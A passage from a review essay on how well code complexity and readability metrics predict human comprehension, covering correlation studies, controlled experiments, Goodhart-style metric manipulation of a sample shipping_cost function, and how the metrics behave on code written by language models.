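- whether the reader claimed to understand but then got most of the questions wrong

Scalabrino and colleagues dropped metrics that nearly duplicated others, which left 73. Of these, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure. The strongest Kendall rank correlations were about 0.16 in size. Kendall correlations tend to be smaller than ordinary ones, and 0.16 would correspond to about 0.25 if the data were normally distributed. One of the two strongest was in the opposite direction from what was expected, with readers doing slightly worse on methods with more "textual coherence", which is supposed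 to make code easier to read. Scalabrino and colleagues called their findings a bold negative result.

The largest of 73 correlations is probably an overestimate, because it was selected for being the largest. An earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations, found ten metrics that correlated weakly with reading time, but only one was left with 444 evaluations.

However, the result also reflects how much readers differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correctness scores of people reading the *same* method had an average variance of 0.13. *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) lists how many readers got each score, and the variance of all the scores together, calculated from those counts, is about 0.14. Differences between methods therefore account for roughly a tenth of the variation at most, and no metric computed from code alone could have a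 correlation much above 0.3 with one reader's score. A correlation of 0.2 is respectable given that limit, and a metric with such a weak correlation can still predict the average reader's score fairly well.

The questions may also have put structural metrics at a disadvantage. A reader can follow every branch of a method and still not know what an abbreviation stands for or why the code calls a database library. Scalabrino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-line snippet that fetches a web cookie. The snippet is short and has clear names, but a reader who has never used the library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

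Five experienced developers also discussed four of the methods in interviews. All five mentioned the quality of names, four mentioned comments, and only two mentioned nesting. Four of the five did not understand the method that had the worst results in the main study, yet two developers called it understandable.

### Combining metrics

Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed the first version of the data in 2018, expecting a combination of metrics to do better than any single one. They used LASSO regression, which discards predictors that add little, to predict whether a reader would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Some features of the code had small but statistically significant correlations with understanding. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, the model achieved an area under the curve of 0.64, meaning it would rank a successful reading above a failed one 64%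 of the time, against 50% for guessing. Trockman and colleagues thought more data could lead to a useful metric.

Scalabrino and colleagues tried combinations of metrics on their larger dataset and reached 0.72, but their most accurate model misclassified a third of the readings. When they predicted the share of correct answers, the correlation between prediction and result rose to 0.37, with an average error of about one question out of three. Reading times remained almost unpredictable. The best correlation was 0.18, and predictions were off by about two minutes, although the average reading took less than two and a half minutes.

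Trockman and colleagues were right that combinations help, but part of the gain does not come from the code. The reader's Java experience was among the chosen predictors for five of the six measures. Scalabrino and colleagues also trained on all evaluations but one and tested on that one, so the training data included other people's results for the same method. A flexible model could identify a method by its metric scores and base its prediction on those results, which would not work on new code.

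De Silva and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter comparisons. They trained 1,925 classifiers on these data and on Buse and Weimer's ratings, and compared each with simple baselines such as always predicting the most common answer. Fewer than half beat the baseline.

### Average readers

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) searched the literature for experiments on understanding code and found ten with usable data, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. They averaged the readers' results for each snippet, correlated those averages with cognitive complexity within each dataset, and then pooled the correlations. They kept the measures separate because the datasets measured different things.

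| What the experiments measured | Datasets | Snippets | Pooled correlation with cognitive complexity | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

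If cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to understand, it should correlate positively with time and with the combined measure, since higher values of both mean harder code, and negatively with the other measures. It correlates fairly well with time and poorly with correctness. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it, until they are confident of the answer. The researchers concluded that cognitive complexity was the first metric based purely on code to be validated as a measure of at least some aspects of understanding.

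The total of 24,000 evaluations makes the evidence look larger than it is. About half are ratings that Buse and Weimer's students gave to 100 short snippets, and these ratings don't measure time or correctness. The ranges are also very wide, so 0.54 is an average of conflicting results.

The kind of task probably matters. In four of the nine datasets with times, readers had to work out what the code would output by executing it in their heads, and every branch and loop adds a step to that. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an earlier study of a first-year Java exam in which cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated with students' results when they had to trace code, but not when they had to explain in plain English what it did. The metrics may therefore track the effort of tracing code better than they track understanding of what it is for.

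These figures imply very different regressional effects. If error is independent of comprehension, the variance of the error is 2.4 times that of the goal at a correlation of 0.54, and 58 times at 0.13. In the normal model of best-of-n, picking the simplest of a thousand candidates would then improve reading speed by about 1.75 standard deviations but correctness by only 0.42. Both estimates are optimistic because the correlations come from comparing different functions, while the candidates are versions of the same function.

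### Skill and experience

A small pair of experiments shows that differences between readers can easily hide a correlation. Lavazza and two co-authors (2023) gave faulty Java methods to three master's students with similar experience and timed how long they took to find and fix each bug. Models based on code metrics predicted these times with average errors mostly between 27% and 32%. The 28 methods were more demanding than those in most such studies, with a mean cognitive complexity of 16.5.

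*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues) repeated the experiment in 2024, with seven undergraduates in Cyprus repairing the same methods. This time the best two models had average errors of 42% and 48%, even though they covered only the successful repairs, and plots of time against the metrics showed no visible correlation. For eight methods, at least one student fixed the code and at least one other could not. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest.

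Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that skill affects understanding much more than the code's features do, and that the code's influence is visible only among similar readers. They found the same wide spread between readers in Scalabrino and colleagues' data. Their conclusion is plausible, but the replication is weak evidence that the correlation is absent, and data from three students are equally weak evidence that it exists. In the replication, seven students attempted at most eight methods each, for a total of at most 56 attempts, or two per method, which is too few to average out the differences between students. Even with perfect averages, a study of 28 methods would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time.

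Variation between readers is separate from error in the metric. If choosing the simpler of two functions saves readers 20 seconds on average, it saves that much whether their times are all alike or range from one minute to ten. The spread only makes the benefit harder to detect in an experiment. Pooled correlations are therefore a better guide to the regressional effect than correlations for individual readers, as long as the goal is code that people in general can understand.

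### What remains when length is fixed

Longer code usually has more branches, deeper nesting and more symbols, so complexity metrics tend to rise with length. A correlation between complexity and reading time could simply mean that more code takes longer to read.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure as a Predictor*, Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) reused the ten datasets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues had assembled and added older metrics, including logical lines of code. They trained models on each metric to predict readers' average results, testing each model on a snippet left out of its training data. They then compared the errors of the cognitive complexity models with those of the others.

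| Cognitive complexity compared with | Negligible difference | Cognitive complexity better | Other metric better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Logical lines of code | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Halstead's calculated length | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A line count did as well as cognitive complexity, the metric that SonarSource designed to measure understandability. For the 40 JavaScript snippets in one dataset, predictions of reading time were off by 27% on average with cognitive complexity, 23% with lines and 21% with cyclomatic complexity. Models that combined several metrics were hardly any better with cognitive complexity than without it. For the code methods in Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset, for example, the error for reading time was 46% with it and 47% without. Lavazza and colleagues suspect that the metrics perform so similarly because they correlate with one another.

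Equal performance does not mean that complexity adds nothing to length. If C is complexity, L length and T reading time, the correlation that remains between complexity and time at a fixed length is

r = (r_CT − r_CL r_LT) / √((1 − r_CL²)(1 − r_LT²))

where each r on the right is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Suppose that complexity and length each have a correlation of 0.54 with time. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, then 0.21 remains, and if it is 0.9, then 0.15 remains. (Both values are assumptions, for illustration.) On these numbers, complexity would still matter at a fixed length, but much less than the pooled figure suggests.

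Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset comes closest to testing cognitive complexity on real code with length held fixed, because the upper limit they set on method length is little more than twice the lower one. The methods' cognitive complexity still ranges from 0 to 46, the widest range in the ten datasets, so it had plenty of room to predict differences in reading time. The model based on cognitive complexity missed average reading times by 50%, while the one based on lines missed them by 52%. This suggests that cognitive complexity predicts little once length is nearly fixed, though noisy averages from nine readers per method would also make any metric look weak.

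Brain imaging suggests why it is so hard to find a metric that outperforms code size. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, 2021) reports an experiment in which 19 people read short snippets in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Peitek and four colleagues compared more than 41 metrics with the readers' brain activity, behavior and own ratings. The metrics explained the results only to a limited degree. The amount of text drove readers' attention, and vocabulary size, the number of different symbols in the code, burdened their working memory. In the dissertation *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension*, Peitek (2022) adds that complexity metrics "are often misused in practice".

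The finding about vocabulary fits the comparison above, in which Halstead's calculated length did slightly better than cognitive complexity. Despite its name, it doesn't count how long the code is. Its formula is

η₁ log₂ η₁ + η₂ log₂ η₂

where η₁ is the number of distinct operators and η₂ the number of distinct operands. It is really a measure of vocabulary. That may make it a better predictor on ordinary code, but reusing names for unrelated things lowers it, just as it lowers Halstead volume.

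Mental load measured by electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) also diverges from the complexity metrics. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, the measured load of 26 programmers agreed with the effort they reported, but both deviated considerably from the metrics for some programs. Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023), in *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, found that programs with higher cyclomatic or cognitive complexity often did not require more mental effort than programs with lower scores. This is worse for selection than random scatter around a rising trend, because over part of the range, code with lower scores could be harder to understand.

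An optimizer can lower a complexity score by deleting unnecessary code, which also leaves less to read. If most of the correlation comes from length, restructuring code without shortening it changes only the part of the score with the least evidence behind it.

### Choosing between two pieces of code

To pick the best of several candidates, a team only needs to know which is easiest to understand, not how hard each one is. De Silva and colleagues argue that relative difficulty is a better target for prediction because measurements of comprehension are so noisy. They formed pairs from the 50 methods of Scalabrino and colleagues and the 100 snippets of Buse and Weimer, then trained models on 84 code features to predict which item in each pair people had found easier.

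They scored the models with F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. Models that judged one snippet at a time beat the baselines by up to 33.4%. Models that compared two snippets beat them by up to 137.8% when predicting readers' average results and by up to 74.7% for individual readers.

The gap is partly due to different baselines. When the models judged the correctness of one method at a time, always guessing the most common answer gave an F1 of 0.63, so even a perfect model could have improved on it by only 59%. Comparisons between two methods have three possible outcomes, so their baselines are lower and leave more room for improvement. The 2,500 pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 50 methods.

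Even so, this is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to select code automatically, because it suggests that surface features contain more information about comprehension than the single metrics capture. But the pairs consist of unrelated pieces of code, so a model can succeed by detecting which piece does the harder job. That would not help it choose between two versions of `shipping_cost`, which do the same job.

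### Ordinary scores and unusual programs

The code snippets in these studies are small. Half of those that Lavazza and colleagues analyzed have no more than 9 logical lines and a cognitive complexity of 2 or less. Only two of the ten datasets contain any code with a cognitive complexity above 15, SonarQube's default limit for a function, so researchers have the least data in the range where companies enforce the metric. Muñoz Barón and colleagues decline to recommend a threshold because of this lack of data.

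At the other end of the scale, eight of the ten datasets include snippets with a perfect cognitive complexity score of 0, mostly because people write plenty of short code without branches. The version of `shipping_cost` that replaces conditions with multiplication also scores 0, so a team couldn't tell from the score that it differs from the code in the studies. Extremal Goodhart can therefore occur even at a score that researchers have covered thoroughly, if an optimizer reaches that score with a kind of program that people rarely write.

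Most of the readers were students. Muñoz Barón and colleagues list three of their datasets as coming from professionals, but one of these is Scalabrino and colleagues', in which 50 of the 63 participants were students. Kapitsaki and colleagues defend using students because difficult code takes everybody longer than easy code, even if professionals are faster overall. This argument works for difficulties that all readers share but less well for unfamiliar libraries, since a method can be hard for students and trivial for people who use the library every day.

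The most serious limitation is that the researchers compared scores across functions that mostly do different jobs, and did not change a function's score to see how that affected its readers. Larger samples and better readers would not fix this. If task difficulty accounted for the whole correlation of 0.54, rewriting a function to lower its score would not save readers any time.

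## Controlled experiments that change the measured feature

An easy task usually leads to short code with few branches, which helps readers, but it also gives them less to grasp however a programmer writes the code. Rewriting a function to lower its complexity score changes the code but not the task, so any benefit to readers has to come from the rewrite.

To see how much this matters, write reading time as

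R = aC + bD + noise

where C is the complexity score, D is the difficulty of the task, and all three are in standard deviations. The effect of the code itself is a, and b is the effect that task difficulty has directly. Across many functions, the correlation between score and reading time is then a + br, where r is the correlation between C and D. Suppose r is 0.7. The pooled correlation of 0.54 between cognitive complexity and reading time fits a = 0.54 and b = 0, in which case lowering the score saves as much time as the correlation promises. It fits a = 0 and b = 0.77 equally well, and then lowering the score saves nothing.

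Experimenters can separate the effect of the code from that of task difficulty by writing several versions of the same function and assigning them to readers at random. Task difficulty is the same for every version, so a difference in readers' results between versions comes from the code.

### Changes that help readers

Johnson, Lubo and colleagues (2019) tested two popular rules in *An Empirical Study Assessing Source Code Readability in Comprehension*. The rules were to minimize nesting and to avoid `do`-`while` loops, which check their condition at the end. Lubo Argumedo (2019) gives detailed results in *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión*, a thesis on the same experiment. The 275 participants were mostly students, and 62% had no professional experience. Each rule had four small problems, such as turning an exam mark into a letter grade,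 and each problem had four Java solutions, which covered every combination of following or breaking the rule and having or not having a bug. Every participant read one solution to each problem. They then answered a multiple-choice question and judged whether the code was correct, without being able to look at it again.

| Outcome | Effect of less nesting | Effect of avoiding `do`-`while` |
|---|---|---|
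| Reading time | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice question | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Judging whether the code is correct | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Confidence in own answers | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Rated readability | 1.10 | 0.07 |

The effects are differences between averages, measured in standard deviations. All the nesting effects are statistically significant except the one on judging correctness, and none of the `do`-`while` effects are. An effect of −0.48 means that someone reading the flatter version would finish before someone reading the nested version about 63% of the time. Task difficulty therefore can't explain all of the correlation between complexity and reading time. The effect on correct answers is tiny, which matches the correlation studies, where cognitive complexity also correlated much more strongly with time than with correctness.

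However, the flatter methods were about six lines shorter on average, and Lubo Argumedo suspects that the shorter length explains the time saved. The experiment held the task constant but not the length, so it can't show that nesting itself slows people down.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues found that professional C# developers located a defect faster when names were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) notes that names often provide the main clues to what code is about, so experimenters who want to study something else may have to use meaningless names. The best-known complexity metrics, however, give `x` and `heavy_item_fee` the same score.

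In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), participants, about half of them students, simulated and modified Java code better when labels named the algorithms in it. The result for time is less certain because some participants may have used all the available time to collect more points.

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, report the most detailed experiment on control structures. They recruited 220 professional developers, with an average of 5.6 years of experience, for an online game in which each had to work out the output of up to 15 code snippets. Of the 40 snippets, 33 check whether a number lies in any of two, three or four ranges. Programmers differ a lot in speed, so Ajami and colleagues compared each person's times on related snippets.

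The biggest difference was between loops and `if`s. People who answered both kinds correctly took 40.5 seconds on average for the versions with a `for` loop and 17.8 seconds for those with nested `if`s. Mistakes were also more common with the loops, at 39% against 21%. Yet the loops score better on length and complexity. For three ranges, one of the nested versions has 21 lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 7 and a cognitive complexity of 13, while a loop containing one compound condition takes a few lines and scores about 4 on both complexity metrics. A team that replaced the `if`s with the loop would improve all three scores but more than double the reading time.

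The task probably exaggerates this result, because to say what a loop prints, a reader has to work through it mentally once for each range. A reader who only wants to know what the code is for might prefer the loop, and almost everybody would if there were fifty ranges.

Other changes had sizable effects without altering the cyclomatic complexity at all:

- Readers made mistakes on 8% of the conditions that listed the three ranges directly, but on 36% of those that listed everything outside the ranges and negated the whole list. Another way of using negation made no clear difference.
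- Loops that counted down took 27% longer than loops that counted up.
- Loops with unusual bounds, for example starting at 1 where programmers expect 0, took no longer to read but raised the error rate from 23% to 39%.

Ajami and colleagues suggest that readers of the unusual loops saw what they expected to see. These readers were as quick as before but got the wrong answer, which is a concern for anyone who uses a single measure of comprehension. Across all 40 snippets, the correlation between average time and error rate was only 0.35.

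The experiment also varied the number of ranges in the task. Tasks with three ranges took 24.0 seconds and tasks with two took 20.6, so removing a third of the conditions reduced the time by about 14%. The choice of construct had a much larger effect.

### Changes that make no clear difference

The other rule in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, avoiding `do`-`while`, changed nothing they measured. They tested both rules because the rules were old and popular but had little evidence behind them. Roberto, Gheyi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Assessing Python Style Guides* that many style guides likewise lack empirical studies to validate their recommendations.

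Turning nested `if`s into one long condition also made little difference to how long readers took, although it changes the scores a lot. For three ranges, the single condition takes 5 lines and the nested version takes 21. The single condition's cognitive complexity is 7 on a literal reading of Campbell's rules, compared with 13 for the nested version. Readers took 19.2 seconds for the single condition and 17.1 for the nested version, a difference that could be due to chance.

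Error rates are harder to interpret. Readers got the single condition wrong 8% of the time and the nested version 18% of the time. Ajami and colleagues count this as no significant difference, but they tested only whether the single condition was harder. Their p-value of 0.999 implies that a test in the other direction would have been significant. Error rates were almost the same in two other pairs, where the ranges were arranged differently. Overall, a large reduction in length and cognitive complexity saved no time and prevented errors in one of the three pairs.

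### Changes that help in some programs and hurt in others

Splitting a long function is a standard way to get under a complexity limit. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they read eight small programs. Each participant saw four programs with all the code in one method and four with part of the logic moved to a separate method with a meaningful name. The split reduced the time readers spent on the affected lines by 70% to 79% in two tasks, calculating a factorial and finding the highest grade. It increased that time by 108% to 167% in three others, including calculating the area of a square, where readers kept looking back and forth between the method and the line that used it.

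The exact percentages are not very reliable, because all the participants were beginners and only about 16 of them saw each version of a program. The pattern is still plausible, since moving complicated logic into a well-named function spares readers some work, while moving a single multiplication only makes them look for it. This supports splitting functions that are hard to follow. But a team that tracks average complexity per function has a reason to split much further, because every trivial function it adds lowers the average.

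In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) also found mixed effects. They gave 20 computer science students 12 Java programs, with comments on nearly every line or with none, and asked what each program would print. On a scale that weights speed and correctness equally, comments changed performance by between −30% and +34%. They improved performance on five programs, reduced it on four and had mixed or neutral effects on the other three.

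| Program | Correct without comments | Correct with comments | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a peak in an array | 70% | 30% | 191 s | 272 s |
| Listing prime numbers | 60% | 100% | 339 s | 189 s |

With about ten readers per version, a fall from seven correct answers to three could easily be due to chance. But a metric that rewards comments cannot distinguish these cases. If Radon's version of the Maintainability Index applied to Java, its comment term would add about 28 points out of 100 to the first program and 27 to the second.

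The evidence on indentation conflicts as well. In *Indentation*, Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues showed 22 people four Java programs of 17 lines each, indented by zero, two, four or eight spaces. They found no effect of indentation on correctness, time, rated difficulty or eye movements. They were repeating a 1983 experiment in which 86 programmers understood a longer Pascal program best with two or four spaces. In 2023, Morzeck and colleagues found that code without indentation took 179% longer to read on average. Their programs consisted of `if`s and print statements, so indentation let readers skip blocks that did not apply. Bauer and colleagues' readers had to follow a calculation line by line, so they could skip much less.

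Experiments have produced conflicting results even on naming style. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* cites one in which people read `names_like_this` faster than `namesLikeThis`, whereas Lubo Argumedo cites evidence in favor of `namesLikeThis`, especially for beginners. Inconsistent style does attract attention. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers reviewing a Java file looked more often and for longer at code in which the experimenters had introduced faults, and misused capital letters were among the faults that drew the most attention. But the reviewers were judging whether to trust and reuse the code, so the study shows extra effort but doesn't show worse understanding.

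### What readers like

People's opinions of code changed much more than their performance. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, reducing nesting raised readability ratings by 1.10 standard deviations, about nine times the improvement in correct answers. When participants saw two versions side by side, 67% called the one without `do`-`while` more readable, although avoiding `do`-`while` had no measurable benefit. Many of the 58 beginners whom da Costa and colleagues surveyed preferred split methods, even though splitting had slowed other beginners in some tasks. The students in Abdelsalam and colleagues' study rated comments as helpful, but their ratings did not reliably match their results.

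Some studies measure only readers' opinions, so they can't detect a gap between how readable people rate code and how well they understand it. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed experiments with human readers and found that 16.7% relied on opinions alone. *Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024), for example, confirms that comments improve readability ratings but doesn't show whether they help anyone understand the tests.

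The learned readability models are trained on ratings of this kind. Even if a model predicted people's opinions perfectly, optimizing code for its score could produce code that people like more but don't understand any better.

### Which changes affect the scores

| Change to the code | Effect on readers | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Less nesting | Faster, barely more accurate | Cognitive complexity improves |
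| Full words as names | Faster | None on complexity |
| Labels that name the algorithm | More accurate | None, unless the tool counts comments |
| Usual loop bounds and direction | Faster or fewer errors | None on complexity |
| Plain conditions in place of negated ones | Fewer errors in some cases | None on cyclomatic complexity |
| `if`s in place of a loop | Much faster, fewer errors | Length and complexity get worse |
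| One condition in place of nested `if`s | No clear difference | Length and cognitive complexity improve |
| Avoiding `do`-`while` | No difference | Little or none |
| Splitting a method | Depends on the task | Complexity per method usually improves |
| Comments on most lines | Depends on the program | Radon's index improves |
| Indentation | Depends on the program | None on complexity |

Reducing nesting is the only change here that clearly helps readers and also improves a complexity score. Most of the other helpful changes concern what names and labels mean, or whether code does what an experienced reader expects, and the complexity metrics don't measure either.

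*Improving Source Code Readability* (2019) examined 548 changes from 63 projects that developers had explicitly described as readability improvements, and found that existing readability models failed to capture the improvement. Other tools, including style checkers, did capture characteristics specific to these changes, so a better automatic metric may be possible. However, Feitelson (2023) argues in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* that one developer may misunderstand names that another chose, and that people differ so much that a comprehensive complexity metric may be impossible.

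### Two rewrites of the example

The original `shipping_cost` has a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and a cognitive complexity of 8. This version should be better for both the score and the reader:

```python
def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    cost = 0
    for item in order:
        if item.weight <= 20:
            fee = 0
        elif customer.is_member and not item.fragile:
            fee = 5
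        else:
            fee = 15
        cost += fee
    return cost
```

The three possible fees are now listed at one level, and a reader can stop at the first line that applies. Cognitive complexity falls to 6 because the second condition is no longer nested inside the first. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that people would read this version somewhat faster. The gain may be small, though, because their flatter methods were shorter than the nested ones, while this version is two lines longer.

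In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this is an intervention on a shared cause. Deep nesting raises the score and also gives readers more conditions to remember, so reducing it improves both. But the intervention also weakens the metric. Once a team has flattened all its functions, the remaining differences in cognitive complexity come mostly from other things, such as the number of cases in the business rules, and lowering the score further may not help readers.

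The second rewrite gives the same results and again relies on Python booleans counting as 1 or 0:

```python
def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    cost = 0
    for item in order:
        row = (item.weight > 20) * (1 + (customer.is_member > item.fragile))
        cost += (0, 15, 5)[row]
    return cost
```

The comparison `customer.is_member > item.fragile` is true only when the customer is a member and the item is not fragile. The first line of the loop calculates a position, and the second looks up the fee at that position.

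| Version | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Flat list of fees | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Calculated lookup | 6 | 2 | 1 |

This is metric manipulation. The programmer has removed the `if`s and the `and` that the tools count, but the reader still needs to understand every condition and now has to decode the arithmetic first. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, manipulating the metric leaves the goal unchanged. With code, it will often make the goal, readability, worse, because the tool computes the score from the same text that people read. Ajami and colleagues' slowest three-range snippets were loops that calculated each range's limits from a counter. People needed 46.6 seconds for those, compared with 18.3 for nested `if`s.

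The calculated lookup ranks first on all three scores. A programmer trying to reduce cognitive complexity by a point or two might well write the flat list, but a search for the lowest score would lead to the lookup instead.

Both rewrites leave the numbers 20, 5 and 15 unexplained. Naming them, for example `HEAVY_ITEM_KG` and `MEMBER_FEE`, would probably help readers without changing either complexity score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored additional cause, meaning that several things affect the goal and the metric relates to only some of them. It can make the regressional effect worse, so a team that only picks the best-scoring version, without editing anything, also leaves the quality of the names to chance.

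## Field data and validation studies on machine-written code

When someone asks a language model for a function, the model is usually not optimizing a readability score, so its output shows how the metrics behave on machine-written code before optimization. If a metric already fails on such code, its failure under heavy optimization may have little to do with the optimization. Researchers established the correlations between metrics and comprehension on human-written code, and a model may write short or simple code for different reasons than a person would. The switch from human to machine authors could therefore be what Manheim and Garrabrant call a regime change.

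Many studies of AI-written code can't test whether readability metrics work on such code, because they use those metrics to measure quality. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of such studies, describes one that used cyclomatic and cognitive complexity to judge how understandable GitHub Copilot's suggestions were. A low score in that study indicates understandable code only if the metrics are valid for AI-written code.

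### The human baseline

Complexity limits affect only a minority of the Python and Java functions people write. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions, whose cyclomatic complexity averaged 4.0 in Python, 3.7 in Java and 6.0 in C. Since no function can score below 1, an average of 4.0 means at most 30% of the Python functions can exceed McCabe's limit of 10, and the real share is probably much smaller. In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) examined 50 long-lived projects as they stood in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the median project, cognitive complexity averaged 1.2 per function in Java and 1.7 in Python, far below SonarQube's default limit of 15.

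*Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of edits people made to improve readability. Of these edits, 18.2% dealt with complex or long logic, compared with 22.3% for documentation and 20.3% for names.

The researchers did not choose any of these projects for having a complexity limit, so the data can't show whether developers under a strict limit simplify their code or just split it up. The data do suggest that a limit directs effort toward complexity, which people otherwise treat as one readability problem among several.

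### Shorter functions that may do less

Improta and colleagues gave language models the description and first line of each human-written function and had them write the rest. They used DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for Python, Java and C, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and its gpt-oss-20B for C. The AI columns below show the mean across the three models for each language.

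| | Python, human | Python, AI | Java, human | Java, AI | C, human | C, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.8 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611 | 274 | 602 | 297 | 1,030 | 400 |
| Maintainability Index (0–100) | 60.6 | 68.5 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

Every metric here favors the AI-written code. Improta and colleagues warn that this code scores higher on the Maintainability Index simply because it is smaller, and the formula supports this. With the Python averages, it gives a gap of about 9 points, of which 6.3 come from length, 2.4 from volume and only 0.2 from branching.

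The researchers believe the models wrote less because they left out error handling, edge cases and input checks, among other things. They could not verify that the functions worked, since most had no tests. If they are right, the comparison does not hold the task constant, even though both versions started from the same description. Removing error checks may well make a function easier to understand, but the result is no longer the same function. At the extreme, DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python tasks, or about 7%. A script that kept the shortest of several candidates would have chosen an empty answer whenever it got one.

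Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Functional Correctness* against treating short or simple code as good code. They analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests, and separately examined the programs that passed.

This pattern may not hold for newer models. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) on 600 tasks on which the earlier models had done poorly. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, and analyzers found about as many defects in them as in the human ones (933 against 947). In real repositories, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that files probably written by AI did not differ significantly in length from matched human files, and differed only slightly in the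 Halstead metrics. People may have edited or rejected AI-written code before it reached the repositories, which would also shrink the differences.

### An index that depends on commenting habits

The Maintainability Index can be misleading. In Huang and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs of nearly the same size and complexity for the easy problems, but their scores differed by 22 points.

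| | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Comment lines | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Maintainability Index (0–100) | 87.3 | 65.1 |

Huang and colleagues calculated the maintainability index with Radon, which raises the score for comments. A sixth of the lines in o3's programs are comments, which adds about 22 points on the 100-point scale. The comments therefore explain nearly all of the gap.

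In human code, the number of comments may partly reflect how easy the code was to explain. The difference in comment counts between these two models mostly reflects style, so the count no longer carries that information. This can happen without anyone optimizing the index. o3's comments might still help readers of some programs.

### Complexity and defects at equal length

Improta and colleagues also tested whether the metrics predict the defects that analyzers find. In human-written Java, the metrics predict these defects mainly because longer code has more room for them.

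| Metric | Correlation with defects | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Nesting depth | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The correlations shrank similarly for GPT-3.5's Java and for human code in Python and C. With length held fixed, no correlation with security weaknesses was larger than 0.21 for any author or language.

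This result supports the earlier finding from studies of human readers that complexity metrics add little information beyond a line count. The correlations shrink just as much on human code, so the result doesn't show that AI authorship makes complexity metrics less meaningful. The outcome is also a count of analyzer warnings, which is an imperfect measure of readability because a function can be free of warnings and still be hard to follow.

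Among DeepSeek-Coder's Python programs of equal length, those with a higher Maintainability Index had more defects in the design of functions and classes, with a correlation of 0.49 (0.42 in Java). Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model tending to produce simple class-like scaffolding and unused structures, which score well on complexity but also trigger warnings. The pattern disappeared in C, which has no classes. A better score can therefore accompany more defects even when the code hasn't been optimized for the metric, although this happened with one model and one kind of defect.

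### Readability models and programmers' ratings

*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) tested the learned readability models more directly, with human raters and AI-written code. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 working solutions of up to 50 lines. They first interviewed 15 developers about what makes code readable for them, and the developers most often mentioned its structure, style and names. Then 390 programmers, most of them professionals, rated the snippets on 12 such aspects and said whether each snippet was readable. Each rated seven snippets on average, or about 23 votes per snippet.

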